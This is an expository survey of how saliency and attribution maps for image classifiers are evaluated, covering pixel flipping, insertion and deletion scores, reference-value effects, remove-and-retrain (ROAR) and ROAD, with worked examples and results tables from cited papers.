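If an attribution map is faithful, changing the pixels it ranks highest should affect the class score more than changing other pixels. The most common tests of attribution maps check this by altering a photograph's pixels in the order the map ranks them and recording the score at each step. Researchers routinely use these tests to rank methods because they work on any trained classifier without retraining and reduce a map to one number, although that number is harder to interpret than it looks.

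### Most relevant first and least relevant first

Samek, Binder and colleagues described a version of the test called *pixel flipping* in 2017, and the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives it as a short algorithm. The tester sorts the pixels from most to least relevant and replaces them one at a time with a reference value until all have been replaced. After each replacement, the tester runs the altered image through the network and records the output. Plotting the output against the number of replaced pixels gives a curve, which should fall steeply if the map is faithful. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) scores maps by the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better.

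The tester can also remove the least relevant pixels first, in which case the curve should stay high for as long as possible.

Removing the most relevant pixels first tests necessity, because the score should then collapse. Removing the least relevant first tests sufficiency, because the top pixels that remain should keep the score high. If a photograph shows two song sparrows and either one is enough for a high score, a map that ranks the left bird above everything else does well on sufficiency but badly on necessity, because the right bird keeps the score high after the left one is removed.

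In 2021, Khakzar and colleagues used the least-relevant-first order to test their pathway gradient on ImageNet, Birdsnap and CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, maps based on neuron contributions did considerably better than maps that applied the same two formulas to pixels. This is evidence about sufficiency, but the redundancy of neighbouring pixels may not be the only reason for it. Formulas applied to pixels tend to give grainy maps, and a classifier may fail on a scatter of surviving pixels against a blank background even if those pixels carried the evidence in the original photograph.

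### Insertion and deletion

Most recent papers report a pair of scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018 along with RISE. *Deletion* removes pixels from the photograph, most relevant first. *Insertion* starts from an image made entirely of reference values and restores the photograph's pixels, again most relevant first. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked of the $N$ pixels, and let $x_T$ be the image that keeps the pixels in $T$ and has reference values everywhere else. With $P_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the scores, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define them, are

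$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(x_{\text{all}\setminus T_k}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(x_{T_k}\big).$$

The deletion and insertion scores are the areas under their respective curves. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Restoring the top $k$ pixels produces the same image as removing the other $N-k$, so if removed pixels always take the same reference value, the insertion curve is the curve for removing the least relevant pixels first, read backwards. Insertion therefore tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient for the prediction, and deletion tests whether they are necessary. The two tests often use different reference values. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports that Petsiuk and colleagues used zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph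 for insertion.

For example, a classifier might give the label "sparrow" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of a sparrow and 0.05 for a blank image. The tester removes or restores a fifth of the pixels at a time.

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
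| Map B, deletion | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The deletion score of map A is $(0.70 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05)/5 = 0.29$, and its insertion score is $(0.20 + 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.90)/5 = 0.63$.

Map B has a much better deletion score, even though it ranks the pixels at random. It scatters the replaced pixels over the whole picture, and in this example the speckle confuses the classifier wherever it falls. The probability depends only on how much of the photograph is left. With 80% left, it is 0.25 whether the replaced pixels ranked highest or lowest.

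Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score reveals the trick. For any ranking like B, the two curves contain the same values in opposite order, except that insertion includes the intact photograph and deletion includes the blank image. The difference is therefore $(0.90 - 0.05)/5 = 0.17$, and with a thousand steps it would be less than 0.001. Many papers report this difference for each method, sometimes calling it "faithfulness".

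### Scores on CUB-200-2011 and ImageNet

Zhang and McMillan (*Beyond Output Faithfulness*, 2025) computed both scores for the standard methods on 3,000 validation images per network. They explained the class each network ranked highest and replaced pixels with zeros. They recomputed every map themselves because the scores change with the choice of images, target class, reference value, preprocessing and number of steps.

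Several methods in the table below are variations on ones already described. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Lift-CAM combine a layer's channels as Grad-CAM does but weight them differently. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Extremal Perturbation searches for a mask of limited area that keeps the class score high. FG-VCE was designed to explain misclassified images by comparing them with other photographs. Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

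| Method | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG16 | CUB, ResNet50 | CUB, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-VCE | 0.566 / 0.149 | 0.487 / 0.114 | 0.615 / 0.106 | 0.738 / 0.094 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 / 0.139 | 0.453 / 0.102 | 0.612 / 0.098 | 0.728 / 0.079 |
| Lift-CAM | 0.554 / 0.141 | 0.483 / 0.097 | 0.610 / 0.097 | 0.724 / 0.077 |
| Score-CAM | 0.554 / 0.145 | 0.486 / 0.101 | 0.611 / 0.094 | 0.716 / 0.082 |
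| Grad-CAM++ | 0.553 / 0.142 | 0.477 / 0.119 | 0.610 / 0.096 | 0.718 / 0.093 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.516 / 0.149 | 0.473 / 0.130 | 0.595 / 0.098 | 0.727 / 0.095 |
| RISE | 0.480 / 0.125 | 0.431 / 0.103 | 0.583 / 0.085 | 0.697 / 0.082 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 / 0.117 | 0.339 / 0.075 | 0.514 / 0.060 | 0.638 / 0.047 |
| Input gradient | 0.257 / 0.125 | 0.210 / 0.076 | 0.339 / 0.082 | 0.498 / 0.043 |
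| Integrated gradients | 0.154 / 0.065 | 0.098 / 0.039 | 0.118 / 0.050 | 0.097 / 0.033 |

On ImageNet with ResNet50, Grad-CAM has a better insertion score than integrated gradients (0.563 against 0.154) but a worse deletion score (0.139 against 0.065). Integrated gradients ranks first on deletion and last on insertion in every column of the table.

This could not happen if the recorded score were a linear function of the pixels. The score with only the top $k$ pixels and the score with only the others would then always add up to the score of the photograph plus the score of the blank image. Insertion and deletion would therefore have the same sum for every map, and a map that did better than another on one test would also do better on the other. But on ResNet50 the sums are 0.702 for Grad-CAM and 0.219 for integrated gradients. The effect of one pixel evidently depends a great deal on which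 others are present.

A likely reason is that integrated gradients scores individual pixels, so removing its top pixels leaves dots scattered across the image. Grad-CAM and its relatives produce smooth blobs, so removing their top pixels cuts out a patch. The 2020 review ran pixel flipping on the same two architectures and filled the gaps by simple inpainting, which avoids obvious visual artefacts. The curve for integrated gradients still fell by far the fastest at first, then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier fail, and notes that the problem did not arise with occlusion or LRP. Zhang and McMillan's comparison does not include a random ranking, which would have shown how much of the 0.065 could be achieved by removing any scattered set of pixels.

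The small gaps near the top of the table mean little. FG-VCE leads Grad-CAM on insertion by only 0.003 on both ResNet50 networks. In a separate run on 500 CUB images with VGG16, the 95% confidence interval for Grad-CAM's insertion score was ±0.021. With 3,000 images, it would shrink to roughly ±0.009 if the scores varied as much from image to image, although comparing methods on the same images can detect smaller differences than this interval suggests.

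The insertion curve ends at the network's class probability for the intact photograph, so a more confident network gets a larger area for an equally good ranking. Zhang and McMillan's formula doesn't divide by that probability, so the higher insertion scores on CUB with VGG16 don't mean that attribution maps are more faithful for birds.

The reversal also seems specific to convolutional networks. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Schinagl and colleagues found that integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.554 against 0.498) and deletion (0.186 against 0.286). *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) tested the same architecture by blanking its 196 image patches one at a time. Changing the order of removal swapped only the top two of the four methods. The paper's own method, BiCAM, led when the least relevant patches were removed first (0.548 against 0.530), and AGCAM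 narrowly led when the most relevant were removed first (0.161 against 0.165).

Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth maps suit convolutional networks but may be a handicap on networks that process an image in patches. They also cite earlier work that attributes the poor scores of gradient methods to the pooling operations in convolutional networks. Whatever the cause, a finding that Grad-CAM beats integrated gradients applies at most to the kind of network and the kind of test used.

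### How the reference value changes the ranking

Replacing removed pixels with zeros is an arbitrary choice, and the resulting colour depends on how the images are preprocessed. Zero is black in a raw image, but many classifiers receive images with the dataset's average colour subtracted, which makes zero a dull grey.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with 11 different reference values. Some were plain colours, such as zero, the dataset's mean or median, the photograph's own mean or a random colour. Others were two kinds of random noise, pixels shuffled locally or across the whole image, and two ways of scrambling the image's spatial frequencies. The deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed greatly with the reference value, so a researcher could choose a value that made a favoured method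 look good.

They argue that the problem appears even in a linear model, so the quirks of large networks can't be its only cause. For example, a linear model might give an image of two pixels, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, a score of $3x_1 + 2x_2$. Replacing pixel $x_i$ with a value $r$ lowers the score by the pixel's weight times $(x_i - r)$.

| Reference value | Drop from replacing $x_1$ | Drop from replacing $x_2$ | Best pixel to delete first |
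|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 1.8 | 1.6 | $x_1$ |
| 0.5 (grey) | 0.3 | 0.6 | $x_2$ |

The best ranking of pixels depends on the test's reference value. Picard and colleagues prove that when this value is black, the best possible ranking orders pixels by weight times value. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this ranking in a linear model. Integrated gradients with a grey reference would likewise do best on a test that uses grey. A method can therefore score highest merely because it uses the same reference value as the test.

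Their second proof, in which uniform noise between 0 and 1 is *added* to a pixel instead of replacing it, has a sign error. They conclude that plain gradients, which rank the pixels by weight, then achieve the lowest deletion score. But the noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the model's score on average, and disturbing the pixels with the highest weights first gives the *highest* deletion score. In the example, adding noise to $x_1$ raises the model's score by 1.5 on average, and adding it to $x_2$ raises it by 1.0. The main point still holds, because the best order now depends only on the weights, not on the pixel values.

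Insertion rankings on ResNet50 were much more stable across the 11 references, but Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading. They measured distribution shift as the distance, in the network's features, between an altered image and its nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to it. Insertion starts from a blank image, so it favours the method that makes the image recognisable to the network in the fewest steps. This would help explain why methods that restore a whole patch at once do so well in Zhang and McMillan's table.

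A good reference would remove the information in a region while keeping the image similar to the training data. None of the 11 references did both. Those that lowered the logits more also moved images further from the training data. For many of the 11, the network assigned a class with high confidence to an image consisting only of the reference.

Picard and colleagues propose searching, for each network, for a reference image that brings the activations just before the final layer to zero. These references gave a better compromise than the existing ones. But the method assumes that zero activations carry no information, which is doubtful if, as Hesse and colleagues found, some channels drop to zero because a feature is present. It also gives every network its own reference, which makes scores harder to compare between networks.

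Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) changed the scoring instead. They had found that the ranking of six attribution methods depended on how they occluded pixels, so they proposed the *symmetric relevance gain*, which is the least-relevant-first area minus the most-relevant-first area. This is the difference that exposed map B, and it gave more consistent rankings in their tests. Picard and colleagues then tried it with 12 methods and 10 references, and the rankings still changed. They attribute the different result to the milder references in the earlier tests, which removed relatively little information.

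Schinagl and colleagues report deletion scores on ViT-B/16 for three references, the values that replace deleted pixels: black, the average ImageNet colour and a blurred copy of the photograph. All three rank the nine methods in the same order, except that two adjacent methods in the middle swap places. But Picard and colleagues used nine references on a vision transformer and found its deletion rankings as unreliable as those of ResNet50. Agreement among two or three conventional references is therefore weak evidence that other reasonable references would give the same ranking.

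The symmetric score has nevertheless come into use. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) applied it to three convolutional networks, replacing pixels with each image's average colour in ten steps. How the methods segmented the image and smoothed the result mattered more than the choice of method, so these scores don't measure the quality of the attribution formula alone.

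Comparing numbers from different papers is riskier still. For integrated gradients on ResNet50, the insertion score minus the deletion score is 0.089 in Zhang and McMillan's results, while Møller and colleagues report 0.397 on the same dataset. Møller and colleagues restored pixels onto a blurred photograph instead of zeros, and scattered dots presumably do less harm on a blurred photograph. But they may also have used different trained weights and images, so the reference value may not explain the whole gap. For Grad-CAM++, the two differences are closer, at 0.411 and 0.484.

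### When the curves become the training target

If low deletion and high insertion scores define a good map, a network can be trained to produce maps with those scores. Two methods from 2026 do this. Training is difficult because both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, and a small change in a pixel's attribution usually leaves that order unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow.

**AHA** (amortized hybrid attribution), from Schinagl and colleagues, replaces the hard ranking with a soft one, in which each region of the image partly occupies several ranks. Adding up the first $k$ ranks gives a mask with values between 0 and 1. The explainer network learns to minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score. It consists of a frozen, pretrained image network and a trainable decoder, and produces a map in a single pass. An optional refinement adjusts the result for a few steps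 on the image being explained.

**Ra-NEM**, from Møller and colleagues, trains a small network to rank pixels using the frozen classifier's internal representations. For each training image, it draws several random values of $k$, keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, and fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise, chosen at random. Training rewards a high probability for the original class. Random perturbations of the ranking and an approximate gradient make it possible to train with hard masks.

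Ra-NEM's training loss always keeps the top-ranked pixels, so it optimises insertion. Møller and colleagues argue that it also optimises deletion, because the areas under the insertion and deletion curves add up to one when a single reference value is used. But their printed deletion formula also keeps the top-ranked pixels, so it gives the insertion curve in reverse. Under Petsiuk and colleagues' original definition of deletion, the two areas need not add up to one, as the sums for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients show.

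Neither method wins everywhere, even on the scores it was built for. Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet images that it had not trained on and report insertion minus deletion:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |

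Ra-NEM had the highest average of the nine methods that Møller and colleagues compared, but it came fifth on VGG16. Most of its differences from the other methods were highly significant, but its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over integrated gradients on the vision transformer were not. The researchers think Ra-NEM sometimes falls behind because it predicts a map instead of searching for the best one for each image.

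On ViT-B/16, AHA without refinement scored 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion. The best competing method, TIS, which removes subsets of patches and measures the effect on the output, scored 0.142 and 0.638. Three refinement steps brought AHA to about 0.12 and 0.65. On a ConvNeXt, AHA had a lower insertion score than Grad-CAM even after refinement (0.608 against 0.627), but its deletion score was far better.

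Both methods were trained on the score but tested on new images, so a high score is still evidence of what the test measures. Ra-NEM has learned to find pixels that sustain the class score on their own when zeros, blur or noise fill the rest. But we can't tell from the score whether the method found the pixels the classifier relies on or learned how this classifier reacts to damaged images. The second explanation would be somewhat coincidental for a method designed without the test in mind, but a method trained on the test can raise its score this way.

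Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts that target the classifier's weaknesses. They therefore alter square regions 8 to 32 pixels wide, vary the grid at random and penalise isolated peaks. Zhang and McMillan optimised insertion without these constraints and reached a score of 0.849 on ImageNet with ResNet50, far above any standard method. Their deletion score of 0.207 was worse than every standard method's, and there were signs that the class score came from different internal features.

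Schinagl and colleagues' results show that a method's gains can be specific to one test protocol. An earlier method, *metric-driven attributions* (MDA), searches for the patch ranking that maximises the scores on each image. Under MDA's own protocol, which uses 5,000 high-confidence images, an adaptive blur for insertion and black for deletion, MDA has a higher difference score than TIS (0.624 against 0.565). On the full validation set, averaged over three references, TIS scores higher (0.496 against 0.456). The two tests use different images as well as different references, so the reversal has more than one possible cause, but a ranking that depends on the protocol is weak evidence about the maps.

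Møller and colleagues reply that the field already treats these curves as important measures of whether a map captures the model's behaviour, so optimising them is a principled way to build a map. They also see this approach as a generalisation of older methods, many of which look for a small set of pixels that preserves the prediction. They concede that the scores are sensitive to the reference value, the number of steps and the order of removal, but think that training with three references and random values of $k$, and evaluating with both curves, mitigates this. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored better than RISE and integrated gradients whether the reference was noise, zeros or blur, although its own score ranged from 0.261 to 0.466.

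The point about older methods is fair, since RISE builds its maps from the scores of masked images and so isn't independent of a masking test either. The robustness check is less persuasive because Ra-NEM was trained on all three of those references. A reference it had not seen would have been a better test. Møller and colleagues also report that Ra-NEM needs to alter a smaller share of an image than RISE to change the predicted class (17% against 24% on ResNet50), but this is another test that removes pixels by setting them to zero.

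Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are proxies with known shortcomings, and check AHA on other measures to show that its results are not artefacts of the training objective. Two of these measures are still removal tests. AHA did best of four methods on ROAD, which fills the gaps more carefully, and second best on a version of insertion and deletion that takes the size of the attributions into account. It also outlined objects well, coming a close second to MDA, but that is evidence of plausibility.

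Schinagl and colleagues also used unrefined maps from an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to explain ViT-B/16. The difference score was 0.650, only 9% below that of the explainer trained for ViT-B/16 and higher than MDA's 0.624, although MDA had optimised its maps on ViT-B/16. They take this as a sign that the explainers transfer well, since classifiers that get an image right tend to use similar evidence. It also means that a map can score very well while containing no information about the particular network it is supposed to explain.

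They then tested the explainer on a case where the right explanation depended on the network. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet after adding a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses, and accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The explainer, trained on the original network, ignored the circle and highlighted the usual features of the class. Its map shifted towards the circle only as refinement steps brought in the fine-tuned network.

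## Tests that retrain the network or fill in the removed pixels

When removing pixels lowers a class score, the cause may be lost evidence or only distribution shift. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on photographs damaged in this way, it reached 63.53%, so most of the evidence had survived and the original network's drop was mainly due to the shift.

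A tester can deal with this distribution shift by training a network on altered images or by filling in the removed pixels so well that the alteration is hard to see.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues chose retraining and called their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
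3. Train a new network of the same architecture, from random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeat the last three steps for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

Lower accuracy indicates a better map. The opposite test, *keep and retrain*, keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet, Birdsnap and a set of food photographs. They trained five networks on each altered dataset, 2,700 in total.

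The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, this ranking seemed quite good, because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, which is the right result.

On photographs, they compared the attribution methods with a random ranking and with a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the network. The table gives the percentage accuracy when only a tenth of the pixels are left. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that blocks negative gradients at every ReLU. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each of SmoothGrad's 15 noisy maps before averaging them.

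| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 65.79 | 44.33 | 44.81 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 | 59.76 | 62.59 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 | 12.40 | 55.32 |

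Removing the pixels that the three basic methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. This held at every removal level on all three datasets, except that guided backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking at 10%. Ordinary SmoothGrad was generally no better. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps, clearly beat the random ranking. VarGrad brought ImageNet accuracy down to 10.41%.

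The signs of the attributions probably explain part of this. A signed ranking puts the strongest evidence against the class at the bottom, so those pixels are removed last, and many of them may lie on the bird. Squaring the attributions ranks pixels by magnitude alone, which was enough to move the basic methods slightly ahead of random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, but they noticed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

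Keeping the top pixels instead of removing them reverses the order. Integrated gradients beats SmoothGrad-Squared by 7 points on both datasets, presumably because its top tenth of pixels is scattered across the whole bird, while SmoothGrad-Squared's is compact and covers only part of it. Hooker and colleagues considered keep-and-retrain the weaker test because most methods scored within a narrower range. But the reversal matters to anyone who wants a single ranking. Without retraining, integrated gradients did best at deletion and worst at insertion. With retraining, it does worse than random when its top pixels are removed and much better than random when they are kept.

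### Retraining on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap

Khakzar and colleagues used ROAR in 2021 to test their pathway gradient with a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Birdsnap. They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels. They didn't use ImageNet because the 105 training sessions would have taken too much computation. That total comes from seven methods, five removal levels and three repeats, although they count eight methods in their appendix. They summarised each method by the area under its accuracy curve, where lower is better.

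| Method | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Input gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Marginal contribution on pixels | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.702 | 0.243 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| NeuronMCT | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| NeuronIntGrad | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| NeuronIntGrad, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 |

Scoring neurons instead of pixels greatly improved both formulas, but only to about the level of Grad-CAM. NeuronIntGrad was slightly ahead of Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 and slightly behind on Birdsnap. It ranked first on both datasets only after Khakzar and colleagues smoothed its maps with morphological opening, a standard image filter that removes small bright specks.

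They suspected that Grad-CAM's smooth maps raised its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect on CIFAR-10. Its method, InputIBA, scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM until smoothing made their scores equal. In that experiment, removing up to 70% of the pixels, as ranked by integrated gradients, didn't reduce accuracy.

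### Why smoothing a map improves its score

A filter that sees only the finished map can't add information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, make this precise with the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing a signal never increases what it reveals about its source. If $A$ is the map, $\tilde A$ the filtered map, $X$ the image and $Z$ the network and attribution method behind the map, then

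$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X),$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Any improvement from smoothing must therefore come from something other than extra information about the network.

The shape of the removed area is probably the cause. Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle, chosen without using the classifier, from the photographs in CUB-200, the bird dataset that preceded CUB-200-2011. They then retrained a ResNet-50.

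| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can reconstruct a bird from scattered pixels but not a head that lies entirely inside a blank rectangle. ROAR therefore rates a random rectangle highly as an explanation, even though it explains nothing about the network.

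They then applied two simple filters to nine kinds of map on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and a dataset of house numbers. Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that takes the largest value in each neighbourhood improved it in 74, though some of the differences were small. Across the unfiltered maps, the smoothness of the removed area alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

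This makes the Birdsnap and CIFAR-10 results harder to interpret. Khakzar and colleagues smoothed their own maps but not the pixel-based ones, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to smoothness. On CIFAR-10, moving from pixels to neurons lowered the area by 0.167 and smoothing lowered it by another 0.050, which suggests that the neurons contributed something. Comparing equally smooth maps would show how much of the gap remains without the difference in smoothness.

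### A different network with different evidence

ROAR computes its maps from one network and measures the accuracy of others. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than it reflects the particular model. Suppose a classifier recognises a sparrow only by the stripe above its eye, although the streaks on its breast are just as distinctive. A faithful map marks the stripe, but a network retrained without the stripe learns to use the streaks, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score.

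Song and colleagues construct a case in which ROAR scores an uninformative map above an informative one. Each image has two random pixels, and the correct label is the value of the first. The informative map marks the pixel the network is assumed to rely on, which is the first pixel half the time and the second pixel otherwise. When the map marks the second pixel, ROAR removes it, and the retrained classifier can still get the label from the first. A map that always marks the first pixel scores better because ROAR then always removes the label, even though the map contains no information about the network.

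Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated network is a different one and that redundant evidence can hide an important feature. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This is doubtful after the rectangle experiment, where accuracy fell to 5.3% without any map. They also argue that testing at several levels should expose redundancy, because accuracy would drop suddenly once the last copy of the evidence disappears. This is reasonable when a map ranks all the copies highly, but it doesn't help the stripe map, since there is no reason for the stripe map to rank the unused streaks highly.

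### When the mask gives away the class

The gaps left by removed pixels may reveal the class, even if those pixels contained all the evidence. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the classifier must determine whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, so the test blanks out the left side for one class and the right side for the other. The retrained network can then classify each picture by the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good map fails the test.

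Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Rong and colleagues split the information that a retrained network can use into three terms:

$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{pixel values}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask shape}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

The test is supposed to measure the first term. The mitigator is the information the mask would add about the class once the altered image is known. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels carry no information about the class, and the mask carries one bit, which is enough to tell two equally likely classes apart. If the gaps are visible, the image already shows the mask, so the mitigator is zero, the total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, and the retrained network can score 100%. If the filling hides the gaps completely, the mitigator is one bit and the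 total is $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, which is the correct value.

Masks can leak a lot of class information on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the black-and-white masks of CIFAR-10 images. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another small network could detect almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with the fixed colour, so a retrained classifier could easily use the class information in the mask.

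This may also help explain why integrated gradients did so badly in Hooker and colleagues' test on Birdsnap. Accuracy was 60.30% after removing the 90% of pixels the method ranked highest, compared with 38.12% after removing random pixels. Unlike a random mask, a mask computed from the image can reveal the species.

### Filling the gaps instead of retraining

Rong and colleagues' remedy, *noisy linear imputation*, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12, so the weights sum to one:

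$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of diagonal neighbours}).$$

If the direct neighbours sum to 2.0 and the diagonal ones to 1.8, the missing pixel gets $0.333 + 0.150 = 0.483$. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another, so the computer solves them together. Adding a little random noise keeps a network from recognising the filled pixels by their exact averages.

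The change made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
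| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now hardly changed the ranking, so the resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), omits it. Evaluating integrated gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

Two versions of a test can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that either measures faithfulness. Song and colleagues found that ROAD, like ROAR, is biased towards smooth maps. Gaussian blur improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, and the neighbourhood filter improved it in 76. The averaging rule may explain this bias, because it can restore a lone missing pixel quite accurately from its surroundings but can only fill a missing head with a smooth blur. Rong and colleagues also caution that perfect agreement between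 the two removal orders may not be desirable, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses ROAD because deletion and insertion cause distribution shift and ROAR takes a lot of computation. Its method uses second derivatives to find groups of pixels that jointly affect the class score, then gives each group a single score. A segmentation program, which divides the photograph into objects and parts, keeps the groups compact. The table shows the area over the ROAD curve for 1,000 correctly classified images, where higher is better. MoXI also looks for groups of pixels that act together, and DeepLIFT compares activations on the image with those on a reference image.

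| Method | ImageNet: VGG16 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV3 | CUB: VGG16 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Sets | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MoXI | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

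H-Sets beat every other method in the main comparison on all eight combinations of network and dataset. DeepLIFT appears only in the appendix, where it scores higher than H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet networks.

The segmentation matters because ROAD gives higher scores to compact regions. Without segmentation, H-Sets scored 0.59, 0.59, 0.56 and 0.62 on the four CUB networks, below integrated gradients on all but the last. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that good outlines guide the method to meaningful parts of the bird. They may be right, but a compact region would probably raise the score even if it contained no additional information about the network. Applying the same segmentation to the integrated gradients maps would help separate the two explanations.

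### Training the classifier to tolerate gaps

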